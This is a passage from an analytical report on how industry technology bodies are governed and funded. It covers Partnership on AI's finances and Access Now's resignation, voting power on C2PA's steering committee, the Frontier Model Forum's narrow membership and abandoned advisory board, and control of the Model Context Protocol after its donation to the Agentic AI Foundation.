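The founders' early grants ran for several years, which gave the partnership some protection if a founder withdrew support. It received $17.7 million in contributions in 2017 and 2018 and spent $3.8 million. By the end of 2018 it had $13.9 million in net assets, equal to nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate. A founder annoyed by a report could refuse to give more but could not easily take back what the partnership already had.

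Company partners now contribute every year, which spreads the cost over more firms but gives each a regular opportunity to stop paying. The partnership spent more than it received in every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell to $6.6 million. A surplus in 2024 brought them back to $7.2 million, about ten months of spending.

The founders' share of this income is not public, but the filings put an upper limit on it. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, lists large donors with the names removed. Fourteen donors gave $7.05 million of the $7.29 million the partnership received in gifts that year. The six largest gifts total $3.95 million, so six founding companies giving once each could have supplied at most 54 per cent. If Google and DeepMind gave separately, the limit is 60 per cent.

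The true figure is probably lower, because foundations are likely to be among the biggest donors. Seven of the 14 gave exactly $400,000, which looks like a standard rate for companies. There are also seven founding companies if DeepMind is counted separately. If they made those seven gifts, the founders gave 38 per cent of the total in 2020. This is a guess, since other large companies may have paid the same rate.

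Partnership on AI's 2024 filing includes a five-year test that charities use to show they have broad support. The test counts a company's or private foundation's gifts only up to 2 per cent of total support, and at least a third of the total must remain after this cap. Between 2020 and 2024, the cap was about $700,000 per donor. Gifts above it came to $15.0 million out of total support of $35.0 million, and the partnership passed with 52 per cent. Donors who exceeded the cap gave more than $15.0 million altogether, because that figure leaves out the first $700,000 from each. If there were ten, they gave about $22 million, or 63 per cent of all support. The filing does not separate companies from foundations.

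The 2020 filing reported 94 per cent public support on the same test, but this earlier figure is much less useful. It covered only one year and made no deduction for large gifts, although each of the 14 donors had given more than 2 per cent of that year's total.

Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) is the first to split revenue by type of donor, with 53 per cent coming from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy. The founding companies' share must be below 53 per cent if any other company contributed, and the partner list includes Mastercard, JPMorganChase, Sony and Intel. No published figure gives the founders' share more precisely.

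Even without a breakdown, the partnership depends on companies as a group. If 53 per cent of its 2024 contributions had come from companies and all of them had stopped paying, it would have lost about $4.4 million a year. Its reserves would have covered the gap for about a year and a half. Losing any single founder would cost it much less. The ban on earmarking protects particular projects from a donor's preferences, but it doesn't stop a company from leaving because it dislikes the whole programme.

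### Access Now leaves

The clearest complaint about the design came from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that joined in 2019 and was wary from the beginning. Its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* welcomed the chance to work on evidence-based policies, but warned that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards to back them.

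Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020. In its letter to the leadership, it said it had learned from other partners but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had hoped the partnership would change how companies behaved, but did not see that happening. It also said the partnership had not encouraged its corporate members to consult civil society groups systematically.

In the letter, Access Now also objected to what the partnership published. It wanted human rights assessments and firm limits, including an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The partners' views were too far apart to agree on anything that strong. Access Now decided its time was better spent elsewhere, as more governments were becoming open to bans.

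VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported a reply from Terah Lyons, then the partnership's executive director. She argued that changing industry practice takes time and that the partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said taking part had already led companies to make some "incremental choices", such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images). She also pointed to work on fairness and transparency, but would not name the companies involved.

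On facial recognition, Lyons said that the partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and that it was not always the best body to take a position. It had published an educational guide instead.

Her request for patience was reasonable, since organisations rarely change an industry in two years of programme work. But improvements that companies make privately and anonymously cannot be checked, so Access Now could not have used them to justify staying. According to VentureBeat, the partnership also rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had softened one.

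### Protection or cover

Access Now's departure fits two readings of the board's equal division of seats. The favourable reading is that equal seats kept the partnership independent, and Access Now lost an argument in a forum where no member would always win. The more critical reading is that the seats gave companies a respectable setting for discussing their products while leaving them free to sell whatever they liked.

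Facial recognition is the best test because the partners' interests were plainly opposed, and the partnership took no position on it. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology and had seats on the board. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, all partners, had led or supported bans.

This does not prove that the companies blocked one. Directors do not decide the content of projects, and Access Now itself blamed a lack of consensus. But the companies didn't need to block anything, because when the two sides disagree and the partnership stays silent, existing products remain on sale, which is what the sellers want. An organisation that needs broad agreement before it speaks will usually favour whoever is happy with things as they are, even if both sides have equal votes.

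Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, though the Partnership on AI had not recommended a pause.

There is some evidence that the partnership is independent of its founding companies. It took a position on a disputed question when it opposed using algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial. But VentureBeat reported no opposition from a founding company, so this is a weak test of independence. There is no public record of the partnership issuing a recommendation over a major funder's objections, though outsiders may be unable to find such a decision because the partnership doesn't publish its board's votes.

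The critical reading is closer to the truth about the partnership's effect on companies, at least up to 2020, but it is less fair to the partnership itself. The partnership has not gained much power over its founders, but it has become independent of each of them. No founder appears to have taken it over, its chair now comes from a public broadcaster, nearly half its money comes from philanthropy, and its board has moved steadily away from the original six companies.

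Equal seats can reliably stop company directors from passing a decision on their own, including decisions on the research plan, the choice of chief executive and the admission of new partners. The Frontier Model Forum, which has no civil-society directors, lacks this protection. It works only while the public-benefit seats are full and the people in them are willing to disagree. The board's own nominations committee looks for new directors, so company directors help choose the people who are supposed to balance them.

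Companies do not have to follow the partnership's recommendations, even when board seats are divided equally. If all nine public-benefit directors and the chief executive voted to make facial recognition the partnership's top priority, and the staff then recommended that companies stop selling it, Amazon could ignore the advice. It could also stop contributing, while the non-profit partners could do little except complain or, as Access Now did, leave.

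Other rights groups have also left. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and EFF were partners in 2020 but are not on the 2025 partner list. The partnership has not explained their absence, and their reasons may have been unrelated to Access Now's. The ACLU, Article 19 and the Center for Democracy and Technology remain partners. A group that leaves gives up its influence over the partnership, and the companies have one fewer critic to answer within it.

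The partnership's best answer so far has been to ask companies to report on themselves. Eighteen organisations that support its framework for AI-generated media have submitted case studies of how they apply it, with Google, the non-profit Meedan and Code for Africa in the final round. Critics can compare a company's published account with its products, but participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline.

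## Letting newcomers onto the steering committee: C2PA

C2PA reserves no steering committee seats, even for its founders, whereas Partnership on AI sets aside half its board seats for people from outside industry. A company joins C2PA's committee when the companies already on it agree to admit it, and it then pays an annual fee. The committee has changed a great deal under this rule since 2021, but most C2PA members have no say in who sits on it.

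### What the standard records

C2PA writes the specification for Content Credentials, which are records attached to a picture, video, sound recording or document. According to C2PA (2025), each record contains assertions, a claim and a digital signature. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that someone created or edited it. The claim ties them together, and the signature seals the claim. One required assertion links the record to the exact contents of the file, so any later change to the file breaks the match.

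The signature comes with a certificate, like the ones web browsers check on secure sites. Software that reads the record checks whether the certificate came from an issuer on a trusted list. A valid Content Credential therefore shows that nobody has altered the record and that a recognised product signed it. It doesn't show that the content is true, since a staged photograph can also have a valid credential.

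The six founders launched C2PA in February 2021 to unify the technical work of two earlier projects (C2PA, 2021). Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which gave creators a way to claim authorship. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with news. Arm and Intel brought knowledge of chips, and Truepic had developed secure photo capture for smartphones. Eric Horvitz, who then chaired Partnership on AI, spoke for Microsoft at the launch, and Jatin Aythora, who chairs Partnership on AI now, spoke for the BBC.

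C2PA's legal host, the Joint Development Foundation, gave the founders a charter in the form of a template, with boxes to tick.

### The charter's main clauses

The original charter, which the Joint Development Foundation supplied, named the six founders as the initial steering committee. The foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) contains a newer charter, dated 29 October 2025. It keeps the same structure, including three levels of membership, but changes some of the rules on voting and appeals.

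| Level | How to join | Annual fee | Working groups | Steering committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $35,000 | All, with a vote | Names one representative |
| General | By application | $5,000 | All, with a vote | No seat |
| Contributor | Open to all | None | Those the committee designates, with no vote if consensus fails | No seat |

The steering fee was $27,000 under the older charter. Steering and general members also need a separate Linux Foundation membership. An undated C2PA presentation mentions a lower tier for non-profits.

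The 2025 text adds that anyone with a "direct and material interest" may take part, but newcomers at every level still need the steering committee's approval. The committee seems to approve contributors readily, since there are several hundred of them.

The template offered one alternative to letting each steering member name its own representative, and neither option involved an election. Under the alternative, the committee would have chosen its participants by consensus and could have picked them from the general members or contributors.

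**Decisions.** The committee tries to reach consensus, which the 2025 text defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition", as judged by the chairperson. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of three quarters of all eligible steering members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A company and its affiliates share one vote.

To stay eligible under the older charter, members had to attend at least two of the last four meetings. Now they must have taken part in at least one meeting, electronic vote or consensus decision, or proposed a contribution, in the past three months.

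A three-quarters vote can turn a steering member into a general member at the end of its term. The member concerned doesn't vote. The same majority can expel any member without giving a reason, or close the project.

Under the older charter, members could appeal against committee decisions in writing. Under the 2025 text, only steering members can appeal, and only against procedural errors and within 30 days. The chairperson decides the appeal. A general member expelled by the committee therefore cannot appeal within C2PA.

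The steering committee can adopt a new charter from the Joint Development Foundation without a vote of the wider membership, and the charter takes effect 30 days later. The committee can also adopt policies that bind all members, as long as they don't conflict with the charter. A member that dislikes a change can leave at any time by giving notice.

The hosts keep two powers. The Joint Development Foundation owns C2PA's trademarks, so the committee might have to give up the name if it moved to another host. The Linux Foundation spends the fees as the committee directs, but it holds the money and has final authority over its use.

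### Eight arrivals and three departures

C2PA announced each new steering member but, judging by its *News*, none of the departures. The member lists in its announcements show roughly when members left. The last column gives the number of votes that make up three quarters of the committee.

| Date | Change | Members | Founders among them | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Six founders | 6 | 6 | 5 |
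| May 2021 | Twitter joins | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| March 2022 | Sony joins | 7 or 8 | 6 | 6 |
| June 2023 | Publicis, an advertising group, joins; Arm and Twitter have gone | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| February 2024 | Google joins | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI joins | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| September 2024 | Meta joins, then Amazon | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| November 2026 | TikTok has joined (July); Intel has gone | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Arm was still on the committee when Sony joined, according to the announcement carried by CIO Influence, but C2PA (2023) did not list it when Publicis joined. C2PA (2024) listed Intel as a member when Amazon joined. Intel was probably still there a year later, because C2PA again counted 11 members and had not announced that anyone else had joined.

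All three companies remain in C2PA. C2PA's *Membership* lists Arm as a general member, and Intel and X (formerly Twitter) as contributors. C2PA has not explained these moves. The fee is tiny for a company of Intel's size, so a loss of interest seems more likely than a wish to save money. The charter allows a vote to demote them, but there is no public evidence of one.

The chair has also passed from a founder to a newcomer. Andrew Jenks of Microsoft was the first chairperson and still held the post in late 2025, according to *Andrew Jenks*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF. By July 2026 the chair was Clement Wolf, who works at Google according to ITIF's *Clement Wolf*. The chairperson judges whether the committee has reached consensus and rules on appeals, so the change also transferred authority.

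### What the founders can do by voting together

The three-quarters rule makes it possible to work out how much power a group of founders has. Suppose all six founders are on the committee, have one vote each, and always vote together. Suppose also that the committee has failed to reach consensus and every steering member is eligible to vote. Let *n* be the total number of steering members.

| What the six founders can do | Condition | Largest committee |
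|---|---|---|
| Pass a decision alone | 6 ≥ 3*n*/4 | 8 |
| Block a decision | *n* − 6 < 3*n*/4 | 23 |
| Protect a founder from demotion | *n* − 6 < 3(*n* − 1)/4 | 20 |

On a committee of *n* members, the founders can pass a decision alone if their six votes make up at least three quarters of the total, and they can block one if the other *n* − 6 members hold less than three quarters.

Protecting a founder from demotion is harder because that founder can't vote, which leaves *n* − 1 voters, five of them founders. On a committee of 20, demotion takes 15 of the 19 votes, and only 14 members aren't founders. On a committee of 21, it takes 15 of the 20 votes, so the 15 members who aren't founders can demote a founder on their own.

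The founders could therefore pass any decision on their own until at least March 2022. By June 2023 they could not, because five founders remained and a decision took six votes. They lost this power both because new members joined and because Arm, a founder, left. If Arm had stayed, the committee would have had eight members when Publicis joined, and the six founders could still have outvoted everyone else.

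Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic are the four founders now on the committee of 11. With 4 in place of 6 in the conditions above, the founders can pass decisions alone only on a committee of up to 5 members, block them on one of up to 15, and protect each other from demotion on one of up to 12. A decision now takes nine votes, so the founders cannot pass one alone, and the seven newcomers need at least two founders to agree. Demoting a founder would take eight of ten votes, one more than the newcomers have.

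Two more newcomers would bring the committee to 13 and end that protection, since nine of twelve votes would then be enough. But without consensus, admitting a steering member also takes nine votes, so the four founders can block further additions as long as they vote together.

Any three members can block a decision on a committee of 11, because a decision needs nine votes. The short charter on C2PA's website lists adoption by social media platforms among the committee's concerns. For example, Google, Meta and TikTok, which run some of the largest platforms for pictures and videos, could together block any policy that required members to display Content Credentials on their platforms.

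The calculation would change if two newcomers took no part for three months and became ineligible, because the committee would then have nine eligible members and a decision would take seven votes. The founders may also disagree, since a broadcaster and a company that sells editing software have different interests. Outsiders can't easily check whether the founders disagree, because members can't disclose internal information without approval. Formal votes may be rare, but a member that knows it would lose one has a reason to accept the consensus.

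### What the committee controls

The specification begins in the Technical Working Group, which is open to all members. Once the group approves a draft, the steering committee decides whether to publish it as final. Under the 2025 charter, the committee must wait at least 30 days before deciding.

General members have no power on the steering committee, but they have some in the working group. C2PA has 37 general members and 11 steering members. If all 48 joined the group and stayed active, a contested draft would need 36 votes, so the general members could pass it without any steering members' votes. The committee could then refuse to publish it. But 13 general members could also block a draft in the group, even if the whole committee wanted it.

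The steering committee also has authority over the conformance programme, which checks whether products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk to a digital identity group, describes the committee as the programme's governing authority and a task force as its administrator. At first, companies were to declare their own compliance.

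A company that wants its camera or editing software on the list of conforming products signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence. The product can then get a signing certificate from a business called a certification authority. LF Decentralized Trust (2025) described four levels of assurance, and the certificate records which one the product reached.

C2PA also decides which certification authorities to trust. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, conforming products must use certificates that trace back to C2PA's trust list, and conforming software that reads Content Credentials must consult it. C2PA set up its own list instead of relying on those that web browsers or Adobe's PDF software already use because it wanted to ensure that only trusted organisations could issue Content Credentials.

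This gives the committee influence over companies that never joined. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, anyone may implement the specification without becoming a member, but only products that go through the programme can get one of these certificates. Several companies on the committee have products that carry Content Credentials, so they oversee a test that their competitors also have to pass. C2PA publishes the requirements and the results, which would make unfair treatment of a rival easier to spot. One of its lists is much more open, since anyone, including a non-member, can propose a watermarking method for it.

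The committee must also approve sending the specification to another standards body. A version has gone to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. In January 2025, *Authenticity of Information*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, listed it as a draft international standard. By July 2026, DIN listed it as a committee draft, an earlier stage, so the project seems to have gone back a step.

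ISO could provide an outside check on C2PA, because its national members vote on a text that the steering committee can't approve on its own. One of the organisations consulted, an association for information science, voted no, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. It thought the technical details were fine, though, and asked ISO to check which versions of other standards the draft cited.

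### Cost, privacy and small publishers

Critics worry that the cost of taking part will favour large companies. C2PA answers that the specification carries no licence fee and that contributors join for free, but this doesn't address the cost of a certificate. Certification authorities set that price, which C2PA says varies with the issuer and the level of assurance. C2PA still has some influence over the price because it decides which authorities can compete for the business.

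The number of certification authorities may grow slowly. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a post on a software company's blog, argues that most certification authorities and vendors have not yet been through the C2PA conformance programme. SSL.com qualified as an issuer in September 2025, and its guide for applicants, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, describes legal, technical and security evaluations. A large camera maker can assign staff to these evaluations, but a small developer may have to do without the certificate.

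Small publishers that use someone else's certified software avoid most of this work. It is harder for publishers that set up their own systems early, which could use a temporary list of trusted certificates until C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026. Quinn (2025) presented this timetable to the news and photo industry. Work signed while an old certificate was valid stays valid under the old rules, but software that reads Content Credentials isn't required to apply them, so readers might see a warning on authentic pictures.

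On privacy, C2PA says that its core specification doesn't support naming the person or organisation behind a piece of content. Separate groups are developing extensions for people who want to be named. This suits most users, but a record can still include when and where someone took a picture, which could be enough to identify a photographer at a protest. C2PA also leaves privacy policy to the operators of the online stores that keep copies of the records.

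Those with the most at stake in these questions have little power to decide them. The BBC is the only news organisation on the steering committee. The Associated Press and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, are general members and can vote in the working groups. *The New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and Partnership on AI are contributors and can't vote even in the working groups.

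C2PA has not asked for any independent review of its specifications. Others have reviewed them anyway, including the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, which worked with partners abroad. Outside experts can find technical faults, but they cannot make the committee spend more time on small publishers' concerns.

### A committee that chooses its successors

C2PA's design has prevented its founders from keeping control simply by having arrived first. Their seats carry no special rights, two of the six have moved to lower membership levels, and a newcomer holds the chair. At list prices, the 11 steering members and 37 general members would pay $570,000 a year, about a quarter of it from the four founders still on the committee. Non-profit discounts would change these figures somewhat, but C2PA could survive the loss of any one founder.

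It has also helped C2PA avoid stagnation. A standard for labelling pictures is of little use if the largest platforms ignore it, and a seat on the committee gives them a reason to take part. Amazon began attaching Content Credentials to images from its Titan generator when it joined. When TikTok moved up to the committee, C2PA (2026) pointed out that the company was already using the credentials widely. Companies might be less willing to adopt a standard if they had to win an election before they could help run it.

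The founders as a group still meet the test for entrenchment, because no contested rule change can pass if all four oppose it. Their entrenchment is weak, though, because any three members can also block such a change and no founder can do so alone.

Capture by large companies is the greater danger. The committee chooses its own successors, and general members and contributors elect nobody. Seven of its 11 members are Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, which all make AI tools or run large platforms and share an interest in rules that are cheap to follow at their scale. Passing a decision takes nine votes, so these seven need two more. The other four members, the BBC, Publicis, Sony and Truepic, would need the support of five of the seven.

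Adding two seats elected by the general members would expand the steering committee to 13. Ten votes would then be needed to pass anything, so three platforms could no longer block a decision together. The founders would also lose their protection from demotion. The Joint Development Foundation would first have to draft a charter that allowed elections, and nine of the 11 current committee members would have to vote for it if there were no consensus.

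## Deciding how much to share: industry AI forums

Anyone can apply to join C2PA at its lowest level, as a contributor, without paying. The Frontier Model Forum has no such level and admits only companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over a widely used technical standard from Anthropic in December 2025, falls between the two. It has more than 300 members, but eight companies have a right to all but one of the seats on the body that controls its money.

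### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

Four companies founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Representatives of the six companies make up the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum focuses on the risk that advanced AI could help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It identifies good safety practices, supports the writing of standards and shares information.

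To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer eight months behind the leader would therefore probably qualify, but one two years behind would not.

The company also needs a safety record. The Frontier Model Forum requires members to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. Members must have review processes that could delay or stop a release, and support outside evaluations and independent research. They must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

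These rules exclude universities, charities, governments and the independent evaluators whose work members have to support. They also exclude most AI companies, because they build products on other firms' models. The 2025 member list did not include Mistral of France or DeepSeek of China, which both develop large general-purpose models, though it isn't public whether either applied.

Under the safety requirement, a company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated can't join without publicly saying otherwise, and one with poor safety checks can't join until it improves them. This protects the Forum's reputation and gives careless developers some reason to do better, but it also keeps them out of meetings where they could learn how other companies handle safety.

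### The advisory board that disappeared

At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would set up an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy. It also planned to consult civil society and governments within weeks. In October 2023, when the Forum hired Meserole from the Brookings Institution, Reuters (2023) reported that the advisory board was still a few months away.

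By 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had a more ambitious plan. Its website described a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the AI world, including academia and civil society, which would inform its work. By September 2026 the same part of the site mentioned only the executive director and the operating board. The site's menu in March 2026, which listed the Forum's initiatives and publications, had no entry for an advisory board either.

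There appears to be no public announcement of the advisory board's members or meetings, so the board probably never met. The Forum could have taken advice in private, but a secret board would have done little for outsiders, who need to know who is speaking for them.

The Forum doesn't seem to have explained why it dropped the plan. One of its stated aims also changed, from advancing "independent research" on safety in 2024 to advancing "the science" of safety and security now. This may only be a change of wording, since the Forum still lists its AI Safety Fund, a research fund that began with more than $10 million from its backers and partners. The fund gives outsiders money but no say in how the Forum works.

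Even if the advisory board had met, it would have had less formal power than ICANN's individual users kept after 2002 through their delegates on the Nominating Committee.

The Forum does not appear to have admitted any members since Amazon and Meta. Its role may soon shrink, because part of its job is supporting standards, and in September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new body that would write them.

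### Anthropic gives away a protocol

Anthropic took a different approach with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A company that runs a calendar or a database can build one MCP server for it, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then use that server. Model Context Protocol (2025), an announcement on the project's blog, reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol alongside Anthropic's Claude, so Anthropic's competitors were relying on a standard that Anthropic controlled.

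On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation is a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, meaning a pool of members' money with its own board. Anthropic co-founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Block contributed goose, a program for running AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision). OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file that gives coding agents instructions for a particular project.

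The donation divided authority over MCP. The foundation's governing board decides on the budget, investments, member recruitment and the approval of new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction and daily work. In the announcement, the project told its users that "little changes" for MCP.

### Who pays and who votes

The table shows the Agentic AI Foundation's published fees for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, as all paying members must.

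| Level | Fee | Say over the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One guaranteed board seat each; limited to eight companies |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | No board seat; may nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | None |

The eight Platinum places went to the companies that backed the foundation at its launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). All eight are taken, so a company that joins now can't buy one.

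The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* list from July 2026 has eight people. David Nalley of AWS is the chair, and Zhong Wu of Shopify represents the Gold members. Nobody from Block is on the list, so its seat may have been vacant. Anthropic's director is an intellectual property lawyer.

The Gold members get little for their money, since together they elect one director. The Stack, a technology news site, counted 18 of them when the foundation began. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) named another 18 that February, and Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced seven more in October. If none have left, there are at least 43, and at list prices they pay $8.6 million, about three times the $2.8 million that the eight Platinum companies pay.

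The eight companies also fill the Technical Committee, appointing one member each. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic's representative is the chair and Microsoft's is the co-chair. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. Members at every level can join the seven working groups, which cover subjects such as security and online payments, but Platinum and Gold members chair them.

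An earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's fee list, *Members*, said Platinum membership brought "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The current version says "direct input" instead and doesn't mention the budget, but the seats are the same and the board still sets the budget.

The foundation had 305 members by October 2026. The newest included the US standards agency NIST and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, both as Associates without a vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, so it can help choose the Gold director. A charity's say in the foundation therefore depends on whether it can spend $200,000 on membership.

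### Who decides what the protocol does

MCP's technical rules are older than the foundation. In July 2025 the project introduced a formal process through which anyone can propose a change to the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers, the volunteers and company employees who look after the project, then review each proposal.

Under Model Context Protocol's current published rules, Maintainers run particular parts of the project, and Core Maintainers steer the whole project and vote on changes to the standard. Lead Maintainers belong to the core group and can also veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The project calls them Benevolent Dictators for Life, a half-joking title that other open-source projects also use.

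Both Lead Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. So do two of the six other Core Maintainers, Paul Carleton and Peter Alexander, whom the project's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* introduced in 2026. Three of the other four come from AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

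Soria Parra (2025) also wrote the procedure for changing the rules, a proposal titled *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* and dated four days before the donation. Under it, only Lead Maintainers can propose amendments, which must then be approved by two thirds of the Core Maintainers and by LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses the protocol. If one Lead Maintainer leaves, the remaining one chooses the successor.

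These rules limit the Lead Maintainers, because the project previously had no set procedure for amendments. An amendment now needs six of the eight votes, so the four voters employed by Anthropic can't pass one alone. But the Lead Maintainers appoint the voters and can remove them, so LF Projects is the only check that doesn't depend on the Lead Maintainers.

The project has already chosen one new Lead Maintainer since the donation. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Delimarsky was replacing Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented the protocol with Soria Parra and has stepped down. The appointment kept the top rank within Anthropic. The same update welcomed Clare Liguori of AWS as a Core Maintainer, a lower rank.

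Anthropic's hold on the Model Context Protocol is still weaker than a reserved seat would give it. The posts belong to individuals, so Soria Parra would remain a Lead Maintainer if he went to work for OpenAI. Maintainers are also expected to put the project ahead of their employers, and a Core Maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group can't work for the same organisation as either side.

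Competitors can also leave. If Soria Parra vetoed a change that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted to make to how the protocol handles logins, the open licence would let them copy the protocol and develop their own version. They would need a new name, because the Linux Foundation holds the trademark, but they run many of the applications that make the protocol worth supporting. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to avoid such a split.

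Nalley gives some evidence that competitors are content. In January 2026 the project launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show charts and forms inside a chat. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, building partly on OpenAI's software. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance with making this possible, but he chairs its board, and OpenAI already supported the protocol when Anthropic still controlled it. The donation may have made cooperation easier without causing it.

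### The case for keeping membership narrow

Confidentiality is the best argument for a small membership. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum described sharing information among members about risks and how to reduce them as central to its work. By late 2023, some members had already found capabilities relevant to national security. A company that discovers its model can help design a pathogen may be willing to tell five other developers under an agreement, but telling a hundred partner organisations would be reckless.

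This argument justifies closed meetings but not a closed board, because directors can set a budget and choose priorities without seeing the dangerous details. Partnership on AI keeps its directors out of the content of individual projects, though for different reasons. The Forum could do something similar by putting two or three outsiders on its board and leaving technical exchanges to the member firms' staff.

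The Forum also says its members' technical and operational knowledge makes it well placed to find shared problems and solutions. The companies know things about their models that nobody else does, but their own admission rules require them to support outside evaluations, so they accept that useful knowledge exists elsewhere.

Soria Parra defends MCP's approach on grounds of speed. He rejected an open election of new leaders as "potentially disruptive and slow". He also thought 30 days was too long for comments on an amendment when the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks, and settled on five. Prioritizing speed is reasonable for software that many companies depend on every day, since a long dispute over who is in charge could leave a security fault unfixed.

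The Forum hired a director and announced a research fund within three months of its launch, but three years later it had still not set up its advisory board. A small group can move quickly on whatever its members want, and the companies had little reason to hurry to set up the board.

Antitrust law is a weaker reason to keep outsiders off the board. It limits what competitors may agree on, and a meeting of six AI companies could easily stray into prices or release dates, so there is good reason to restrict what they discuss. But adding a university to the board would not make price-fixing more likely, and companies that exclude competitors while writing industry standards could create antitrust problems.

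### The case against

The main objection is that companies should not write the standards that others will use to judge them. The Forum's members all save money if a standard leaves out something expensive. Suppose independent testing would delay every new model by six weeks. If the Forum's account of good practice treated that testing as optional, all six companies would gain and nobody on the operating board would lose.

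The Frontier Model Forum has endorsed part of this case. When it joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, its announcement, *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, called processes that involve many kinds of participants "vital for developing safe and trustworthy AI". The Forum can consistently hold this view and remain an industry club if it sees itself as the industry's voice in a wider body where others also have a say. That defence works only where such a body exists and its decisions matter. The standards body that three of the Forum's founders were planning in 2026 would have no government oversight.

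Nalley similarly writes that the Agentic AI Foundation's projects should develop openly "rather than under the proprietary control of a few companies". The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no member can steer the Agentic AI Foundation alone. Neither statement covers the eight Platinum companies acting together.

How much a narrow membership matters depends on who suffers if a standard is bad. With MCP, the companies that use the protocol suffer first, and they can complain, vote or leave. Their interests overlap with the public's, because everyone benefits when tools work with each other. The overlap is incomplete, though. Carleton has described how attackers could trick users into granting access to their accounts, and those users have no vote. With frontier AI, most of the people at risk are not customers of any member, and they can't avoid the danger by choosing another product. The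 Forum therefore needs outsiders more than the Agentic AI Foundation does, but gives them less authority.

Giving outsiders seats on the Forum's board would not settle the matter. Access Now left Partnership on AI even though the Partnership's board reserved half its seats for outsiders. But outside directors would at least know when the companies had rejected a proposal and why.

### What a handover would look like

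For the Forum, a handover would mean giving a board vote to someone who doesn't work for a member firm, or adopting a rule that lets outsiders decide who joins. An advisory board with named members and published advice would be a smaller step. The operating board could ignore the advice, but others could see when it did.

So far, the Forum's founders have shared authority only with Amazon and Meta, which also build AI models. If each firm has one vote, the four founders still hold four of the six votes.

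Anthropic has handed over more authority. The Linux Foundation now holds MCP's name and provides its legal home, so Anthropic can't take the protocol back. Anthropic has only one vote on the board that controls the foundation's budget, although it still promises to invest in the protocol and maintain its core infrastructure. Most of this authority went to seven other large companies, six of which already used or supported MCP in their own businesses, so the wider membership gained much less.

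The Lead Maintainers still have the final say over the protocol itself. Handing it over would require a Lead Maintainer from another company, or a right for the other Core Maintainers to propose amendments. Both depend on the current Lead Maintainers, because they choose any successor and only they can propose amendments. The other Core Maintainers can choose a Lead Maintainer only if none remains.

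## Moving contracts, staff and money to a new legal body: W3C

Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to an existing host, the Linux Foundation. W3C, by contrast, left its host institutions after 28 years and became its own corporation in January 2023. The new corporation had to take over staff, contracts and money that W3C had never legally held, and one of the former hosts had set the deadline.

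### An organisation made of contracts

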